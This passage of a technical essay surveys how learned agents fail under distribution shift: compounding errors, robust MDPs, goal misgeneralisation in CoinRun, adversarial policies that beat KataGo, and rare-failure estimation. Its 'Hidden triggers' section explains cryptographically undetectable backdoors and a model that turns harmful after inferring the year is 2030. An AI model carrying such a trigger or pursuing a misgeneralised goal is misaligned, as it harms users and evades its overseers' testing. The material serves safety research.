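These guarantees rely on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time, which is possible when the action is a word or a choice from a list. But an insulin pump's dose can be any number in a range, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's dose exactly, and e is close to 1 even when every dose is nearly right.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that small numerical errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even when the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. The theorem covers every learning method that uses only the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

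The proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings, each with its own expert. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well makes at least one system unstable, so small errors grow. In a simulation of such a system, random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because errors from random actions did not accumulate.

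When errors grow exponentially, greater accuracy delays failure only briefly. An error of one millionth that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after 20 steps. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller adds only ten steps.

The theorem does not apply to some more complex policies. One example is action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that over T steps, error can grow by a factor of 2^T with ordinary cloning, but by only about (k + 1)^(T/k) with accurate chunks of k actions. Over 24 steps with chunks of eight, the factor is about 729 instead of 17 million. The same study shows that a policy that acts on old observations achieves the same reduction without chunks. More varied demonstrations can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary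 cloning works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. But they also show that if the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out exponential error growth.

The two groups' theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how closely a policy can match the expert. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the run. Errors can therefore grow exponentially in robotics, but they do not always do so.

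### Language models over long tasks

A language model writes discrete tokens, so the exponential result doesn't apply to it directly. If it completes each step correctly with a constant probability a and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing T steps is a^T. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy is constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At each turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested, which had 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

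Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Models did somewhat worse after a long history even when every earlier answer was correct, and much worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call the effect of these earlier errors self-conditioning. Larger models handled long, correct histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. In the folic acid example, the agent similarly treats its own mistake as evidence about what to do next.

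Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when all their previous answers were wrong. In ordinary models, removing old answers from the history reduced the effect. Asking a model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, although the researchers also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

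Researchers have also returned to DAgger to train language-model agents. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a small student model and a larger teacher took turns at random on software-repair tasks. The teacher labelled every state with the action it would take, and it took a smaller share of the turns as training progressed. On the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the resulting agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than agents trained with the best alternative method. That method also trained the student on states it reached itself, so using those states can't explain the whole gain. Early help from the teacher probably contributed. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a similar method in which the student begins each run and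 the expert completes it.

Whether agents generally become more error-prone during a task is still uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its time horizon. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, which would be the opposite of compounding error.

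Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that we cannot tell from success rates on tasks of different lengths how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If some tasks are much harder than others, the long tasks an agent completes are mostly the easier ones. The failure rate then seems to fall with length even if it is constant or rising within each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during it. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance of completing a task twice equals the chance of completing one twice as long, no matter how much difficulty varies between tasks. If the rate falls during a task, double successes should be rarer than single successes on tasks twice as long. Zhao found that they were more common for five leading models in METR's first data release, which suggests a rising failure rate. In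 a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Double successes would also be common if human time were a poor measure of difficulty for AI, because models would then succeed almost always on some tasks and almost never on others. Distinguishing these explanations would require experiments that vary the length of the same task.

### Planning for the worst transition

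Besides responding to errors the agent has made, developers can plan for changes in how the world responds to its actions. A Markov decision process describes a run by its states, the available actions, their costs and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. A robust Markov decision process allows a set of transition probabilities, and an adversary picks the worst ones for the agent's policy.

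Let U(s, a) be the set allowed after action a in state s, for example all distributions within 0.001 of P in total variation. The lowest worst-case cost from each state satisfies

V(s) = min over a of max over Q in U(s, a) of [c(s, a) + γ Σ Q(s′) V(s′)]

In this worst-case Bellman equation, c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later costs. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V and repeatedly replacing the guess with the value of the right-hand side. According to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), each repetition reduces the largest error in the guess to at most γ times its previous size.

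The equation holds because the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. Without it, the worst choice in one state may rule out the worst choice in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even finding the worst-case performance of a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. The best policy may also need to depend on the whole history of the run.

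A variation on one of Grand-Clément's examples shows how pessimistic the assumption can be. An agent treats a patient ten times, each time with one of two drugs. Exactly one of the drugs works, but the agent doesn't know which.

| What the adversary chooses | Successful treatments the agent can guarantee on average |
|---|---|
| Which drug works, once for the whole run | 9.5 |
| Which drug works, anew before each treatment | 5 |
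| Whether each drug works, separately for each drug | 0 |

In the first row, the agent picks a drug at random and switches if it fails. In the second, it can't learn from past results, so it can only keep choosing at random. In the third, the adversary makes both drugs useless, although the agent knows that one of them works. The worst-case Bellman equation above corresponds to the third row. If the adversary instead chooses separately for each state but jointly for all actions in that state, the problem corresponds to the second row and can still be solved efficiently.

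Another compromise is to assume that a few shared factors determine all the transitions, and to let the adversary change only those factors. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) found that this gave less pessimistic estimates than letting the adversary choose the transitions separately for each state. Separate choices also let the adversary use the full radius at every step. As the first table showed, a radius of 0.001 can then change 63% of thousand-step runs, which seems too pessimistic if the only real change is one faulty scale.

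### How much extra data robustness needs

*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many samples it takes to learn a nearly optimal robust policy. It assumes that a simulator can provide samples from P for any state and action, and that the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. In the table, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of a run, and δ is the acceptable shortfall from the best worst-case value. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

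| Allowed shift at each step | Samples needed | Relative to no shift when h = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | SAh³/δ² | 1 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10SAh²/δ² | 0.1 |
| Chi-square divergence, 1 | SAh⁴/δ² | 100 |

Learning a robust policy under total variation never takes more data than learning an ordinary one, and it takes less when the radius is large. Under chi-square divergence, it can take far more. This is probably because, as with single orders, the worst case depends much more on a rare event's exact probability under chi-square divergence than under total variation, and that probability is hard to estimate from samples that seldom contain the event. A robust policy may take less data to learn only because the worst case is so severe that the details of P no longer matter, so needing less data doesn't mean the agent performs better.

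## What steers a real shift towards the failures

The worst cases so far assume that the shift is aimed directly at the failures. A new supplier or a change of season is not, so one could reasonably expect real shifts to do much less harm. Whether they do depends largely on who or what chooses the situations an agent meets. We again assume that every failure does the same bounded amount of harm, so only the failure rate matters.

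### Copying a test set

We can study undirected shifts by looking at a case where people tried to avoid any shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures, taking pictures from the same sources and giving the people who checked the labels the same instructions. They tested a decade's worth of image classifiers, and every one did worse on the new pictures than on the old ones.

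| Classifier | Error on old pictures | Error on new pictures | Rise in points | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most accurate | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, most accurate | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 |

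More accurate models lose fewer points of accuracy, but their error rates grow by the largest factor. Recht and colleagues conclude from the smaller drop in accuracy that these models are more robust, but someone who counts failures could conclude the opposite.

Chance can't explain the drops on ImageNet, because 10,000 pictures are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. Researchers' years of tuning classifiers on the old test sets don't seem to explain them either, because the newest classifiers should then have lost the most accuracy, and the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test set.

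*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports this explanation. It scores each picture by how easily a model could confuse it with another class, and finds that a shift towards confusing pictures accounts for much of the lost accuracy. Such a shift is close to a reweighting. It moved towards the failures without anyone intending it to, because the same pictures tend to be hard for many classifiers.

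The shift was also larger than its makers intended. The random-features classifier's error rose by 12.5 points, so the old and new CIFAR-10 distributions must differ by at least about 0.125 in total variation, allowing for sampling error. An adversary choosing any shift of that size could have raised the best classifier's error from 1.6% to 14.1%, but the actual shift raised it to 4.5%.

### Predicting accuracy after a shift

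Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy before and after many different shifts. They rescaled each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the function that gave the distance to a flat boundary in the half-space example. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + b

The fit had an R² (where 1 is perfect) of 0.995 for one copy of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for the copy of ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. Neural networks and much older methods usually fell on the same line. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

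Seven of the CIFAR-10 classifiers tested by Recht and colleagues show how regular this is. From the weakest to the best, Φ⁻¹ of their accuracy fell by between 0.42 and 0.47. If we take the fall to be 0.45, the failure rate after the shift is

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.45)

Under the half-space formula, moving every input 0.45 standard deviations straight towards the boundary raises the pharmacy's failure rate from one in a million to about eight in a million. That is one dangerous approval every 12 days instead of every hundred. The worst case for a total variation of 0.125 is 1,250 dangerous approvals a day.

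The formula is only an illustration, because nobody has tested the line anywhere near failures that rare. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still misclassified 1.6% of the old test pictures, and the new test set had only 2,000. But if rare failures behave like common ones under this kind of shift, the total variation worst case is far too pessimistic.

The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that look for tumours in pictures of breast tissue, using tissue from a hospital not in the training data. The new hospital stained and photographed its samples differently. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than guessing. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Adding more variation to the training pictures reduced but did not eliminate it.

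Other exceptions involve spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but do not determine the right answer, such as a sea background in pictures of ships. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds that these correlations can bend the line into a moon shape. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), classifiers learned to recognise coloured digits from data with a spurious correlation and some wrong labels. With enough wrong labels, the classifiers that were more accurate before the shift were less accurate after it. Stopping training before the classifiers had fitted all the wrong labels restored the usual relationship.

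*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports a related problem in language models. It compares versions of a model saved at different points in training. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the correct output, so developers often use it to judge quality. On familiar data, versions with lower perplexity tended to perform better (the correlation between perplexity and the performance score was −0.94). But after a shift, the most accurate version had some of the worst perplexity. The paper attributes the mismatch to growing confidence, since a few very confident mistakes can make perplexity much worse without lowering accuracy much.

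### When equal scores hide different failures

The tumour classifiers illustrate what Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from P but behave differently in use. The training data rule out models that fail often under P, but they don't determine which of the remaining models the procedure will produce. Training the pharmacy's agent twice could produce the two agents compared earlier, which fail equally often under P but on different drugs. The same shift can affect such agents very differently, so a reassuring average over many of them may be a poor guide to the one the pharmacy bought.

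Developers could try to choose between such models by testing them on rare cases, but they may have very few to test on. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting models that rely on spurious correlations. Validation scores were consistently higher than the final test scores, and using them to choose settings sometimes led to the wrong choice. According to the study, if the validation set contains only two examples from a rare group, a long search may select a model that got both right by chance. A model that guesses at random between two answers has a 25% chance of getting both examples right. If ten such models guess independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets both right.

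### A coin that was always in the same place

Even a capable agent can fail when something that was constant in training begins to vary. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

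Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills after a shift but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. An agent with a capability failure would instead get stuck or hit obstacles. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach very bad outcomes that an incompetent one could not.

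*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, so its score doesn't show that it had partly learned the intended goal. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

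This behaviour doesn't make clear whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no clear difference to these estimates. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin.

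The coin was at the end of every training level, so the new levels had zero probability under P, and no reweighting could have produced them. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation.

Two calculations help explain why such a small share can matter. An agent that missed 41% of randomly placed coins, like the one Armstrong and colleagues tested, would fail in about 0.8% of the mixed training levels, often enough for training to correct the problem. And if 2% of P consists of levels like those in Q, no level is more than 50 times as likely under Q as under P, so the failure rate under Q is at most 50 times the failure rate in training.

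If only one level in a million had a randomly placed coin, the agent would lose less than a millionth of its reward by ignoring the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that a policy that pursues a substitute goal can come very close to the highest possible average reward if situations that separate the substitute from the intended goal are rare enough in training.

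How much variation is enough depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

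Langosco and colleagues also found goal misgeneralisation in a game that rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they reversed the ratio, without adding any new kind of object, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

These experiments are easy to interpret because the researchers knew which feature to change. The developers of a pharmacy agent, by contrast, might not realise that every clinic in the training data used the same order form. It is also hard to predict what an agent will learn from several stages of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests agents from more than 100 training procedures in over 250 changed environments, says that comparatively little is known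 about how such a sequence affects behaviour in new situations.

### Opponents that learn to cause failures

The case for worst-case analysis is much stronger when an opponent benefits from the agent's mistakes. In 2020 Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoids in two-player physical games. These opponents, which they called adversarial policies, learned to make a particular agent play badly. An adversarial policy can change what the agent sees only through its actions in the game. The humanoids were less skilled than people, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training.

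*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so P is roughly the distribution of positions in those games. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

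The researchers trained an adversary by making it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but could not inspect its weights. Because the adversary would at first have lost nearly every game against the full program, they started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it on to stronger versions as its win rate improved. Finally, they increased how much KataGo could search.

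The first adversary exploited a rule about how games end by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search, but lost all 1,000 test games after the researchers prevented KataGo from passing too early. They then trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

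This second adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Yet the adversary was so weak at Go in general that amateurs could beat it.

Go enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness. Suppose KataGo lost one ordinary game in a million because of it. An opponent that causes the loss in 97% of games must then produce games that diverge from ordinary play by at least 13.3 nats, more than a thousand times the radius of 0.01 nats in the earlier examples. An analysis within a small radius would have missed the attack, because only the rules of Go limit how far an opponent can move the distribution.

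One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program online.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they alternately trained an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

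The table gives each attacker's win rate. All except the gift attack use a ring of stones.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
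| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Same as above | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

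The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from capturing one in return.

Every defence worked against the attack its developers already had. The May 2023 version of KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary using only 32 visits per move. But the researchers could always train a new attack that worked, often with little computing. Training the gift attack took 6% as much computing as training the program it beat, and the separately trained adversary took less than 5%.

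The nine rounds of training made attacks harder when the Go program searched heavily. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and more training stopped helping. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a way to find varied attacks with less computing might allow a better defence. A robust Go program may still be possible, but the results show that a program can learn to handle many examples of a weakness without learning the general idea, which human beginners pick up easily.

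Similar results have appeared outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Training the network on successful attacks reduced the attacks at its weakest point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

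Searching for failures may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that doesn't need to train an adversary to find situations where game-playing agents do badly.

### Hidden triggers

Someone who trains a model can also create a failure region on purpose. A backdoor makes a model behave normally on almost all inputs but misbehave when a particular condition, the trigger, is present. If the trigger almost never occurs under P, ordinary testing will almost certainly miss the backdoor, however bad the behaviour it causes.

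Suppose every pharmacy order has a random reference number with 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a backdoored agent approves any order with one particular number. The failure rate under P is about 3 in 10³⁹. Testing a billion random orders every second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of finding the failure, but anyone who knows the number can cause it at will.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that testing cannot solve this problem in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that people who can only query the model can't detect with any feasible amount of computing. For certain simple learning methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data.

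This second result covers only particular learning methods, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a modern neural network is undetectable to someone who can inspect the network's internals. Neither result shows that ordinary training produces such backdoors by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that attackers create by tampering with training data from cryptographic ones. Methods that look for triggers in a model's internals therefore still have a purpose.

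A trigger can be public knowledge, such as the date, and can occur without an attacker. A model might behave well until it infers that the year is 2030 or later, and then start to approve dangerous orders. Tests in 2026 would contain almost no evidence of such a date, so the failure rate under P could be close to zero. In 2030 the rate could rise to nearly 100% without anyone having searched for the failure.

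If the pharmacy compared its orders from 2026 and 2030 by drug, dose and diagnosis alone, it might find no shift. Testers who suspected the problem could change the dates on old orders. But the model might also infer the year from new drugs, prices or guidelines, so changing the date alone might not trigger the failure, and testers would have to know what else to vary.

### How much of the worst case to assume

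The right analysis depends on how much the source of the shift can know about the failures, and on what it can change.

| Source of the shift | What it tends to reach | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Cases that are hard for most models | A trend measured on new data, with a check for exceptions |
| A feature that was constant in training | Anything the agent learned to associate with that feature | Tests that vary the feature |
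| People's incentives | Cases that other checks have rejected | A limit on how much more frequent those cases can become |
| An opponent that can practise | The agent's failures themselves | The worst case over everything the opponent can do |
| A trigger | One prepared failure region | The worst case, if anyone knows the trigger or it will occur anyway |

Incentives can push a shift towards failures even if nobody is trying to find them. Suppose other pharmacies refuse one order in 500, and these refused orders include every order that our pharmacy's agent would wrongly approve. Some clinics respond by sending their refused orders to our pharmacy, which they can do without knowing anything about how the agent works. If refused orders become 10% of our pharmacy's orders, the agent's failure rate rises fiftyfold, to one dangerous approval every two days.

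For an opponent, the effort needed to find a failure can be a more useful limit than a statistical radius. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) compares opponents for a model that generates moves in a board game. One chooses the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one, another chooses moves to which the model assigns low probability, and another chooses at random. All of them follow the same rules, but only the first directly tries to cause an error.

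A fraudster who sent random orders to the pharmacy would need about a million attempts, on average, to find one dangerous approval. The pharmacy takes a hundred days to receive that many orders, and someone would probably notice the extra ones. With a private copy of the agent, the fraudster could run the same tests unseen and use the agent's scores to guide the search, as in the attack on KataGo. Even a copy of a similar agent might be enough. The adversary learned the ring attack only against KataGo, but the attack also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs.

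## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A fraudster needs only one order that the agent wrongly approves, but the pharmacy needs to know how common such orders are to decide whether to use the agent at all. Here we assume that the distribution stays fixed at P, that every failure does the same bounded harm, and that nobody is steering orders towards the agent's mistakes. The only difficulty is that the failure rate p is too small to measure by ordinary testing.

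### What a clean test can show

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the rate of dangerous approvals after n clean orders. It works because, for a small rate p, the chance of n clean orders is roughly e^(−np), which falls below 5% once np passes ln 20, or about 3.0. For a bound of one in a million, the panel needs three million clean orders, which is 300 days of the pharmacy's business. If one dangerous approval turns up, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the panel needs 4.7 million orders.

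Estimating p takes much longer than bounding it. The relative error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to 10% needs about a hundred dangerous approvals. If p is one in a million, the pharmacy would take 27 years to collect them.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which a single crash caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million miles without a crash. A thousand cars each driving 300 miles a day would need almost three years, and a software update during that time would produce a different agent with no driving record.

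A long clean record also says less about the future than one might hope. Suppose the pharmacy starts with no idea what p is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean orders, the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After one clean year, the odds of another are therefore only about even. To be 99% sure that the next year will be clean, the pharmacy would need 99 clean years first. It can be more confident than this only if it has other evidence about the agent, such as a good guess about which orders the agent gets wrong.

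### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling uses such a guess without letting it bias the answer. Testers draw orders from a test distribution, G, that contains more of the suspicious ones, and then correct for having done so. The correction works because

p = Σ P(x) fail(x) = Σ G(x) × (P(x)/G(x)) × fail(x)

where fail(x) is 1 for an order that the agent wrongly approves and 0 for any other. The right-hand side is an average under G. The testers draw orders from G, give each failure the weight P(x)/G(x), and divide the sum of the weights by the number of orders tested.

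Suppose the pharmacy can draw on a large national archive of prescriptions, so the testers have plenty of orders but the panel's time is limited. The testers suspect that failures are more common in methotrexate orders for people who have had cancer, which make up one order in 10,000. They take half of their 10,000 test orders from this group and half from the rest.

| | Methotrexate after cancer | All other orders |
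|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share under G | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a failure | 0.0002 | 1.9998 |
| Orders tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous approvals found | 50 | 0 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 50 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000001 | 0 |

The estimate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would need 5,000 times as many orders, or 50 million, to be as precise.

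Now suppose the testers' guess is only half right, and half of the agent's failures are in the second group. The 5,000 test orders from that group have about one chance in 400 of including a failure. In nearly every test, the panel finds only the methotrexate failures and reports half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the rare test that includes another failure, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate to about 200 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but the pharmacy runs only one test. If the testers had taken all their orders from the first group, the average would also be too low.

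*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the test distribution produces many more failures than P does. Its remedy for language models is to look for a test distribution that raises the probability of every kind of failure by a similar factor.

In the ideal case all the factors are equal. If each order either always fails or never does, the best test distribution is P restricted to the failures. Every order drawn from it fails and has weight p, so a single draw gives the right answer. This is also the distribution the adversary mixed with P to produce the worst reweighting. Making every failing order more frequent by the same factor let the adversary use less radius, and it reduces the testers' variance. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because specifying it requires knowing p and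 which orders fail.

Hilton points out that estimating p requires a representative selection of failures, whereas an ordinary search for failures can succeed by finding one weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Testers who have no guess about where an agent fails might train a model to predict it, but that model needs examples of failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind faced this problem with a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, even 300,000 random test episodes, as many as in training, would have had a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

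They used data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. During training they recorded the starting position of each episode, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. This required no extra episodes.

To find a failure with the predictor, the testers draw many starting positions from P, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent fails. They also use the predictor to estimate p by importance sampling. They draw starting positions from P, accept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and run the agent only from the accepted positions. They then weight each failure to correct for this selection.

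The square root appears because chance also affects the outcome of an episode, so the same starting position can lead to a fall on one attempt and not on the next. If two positions are equally likely under P, but one fails 1% of the time and the other always fails, the best test distribution samples the first a tenth as often as the second. When the starting position fully determines the outcome, the risk is 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the best test distribution is again P restricted to the failures.

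The second experimental task was a driving simulator in which any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The first three rows of the table give medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
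| Episodes to estimate p within a factor of 3, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Speed-up | 14 times | 34 times |

Speed-ups are far smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate must account for all of them. The speed-up in time is also smaller than the reduction in episodes, because the predictor has to be trained. Finding a fall took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times faster.

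Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting positions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this usually found failures about ten times faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it failed on and still fail on similar ones, as the defended versions of KataGo did.

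The estimates can also help developers choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the tests could not distinguish between those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers quickly identified the weak versions and made a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

All this assumes that weak and strong agents fail in similar ways. The predictor has to identify which situations are riskier than others, but it can misjudge the strong agent's overall failure rate, because multiplying all the predicted risks by the same number leaves the test distribution unchanged. If early versions of the pharmacy's agent approved many daily methotrexate orders after cancer, the predictor would learn to flag such orders for testing. If the agent picked up that association only at the end of training, or if someone planted a backdoor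 in the finished model, the earlier versions would show no sign of it.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method often underestimates p when the predictor misses a kind of failure. They suggest running a random test alongside it and using the random estimate if that test finds several failures. The random test at most doubles the amount of testing, but it is unlikely to find missed failures that are also very rare.

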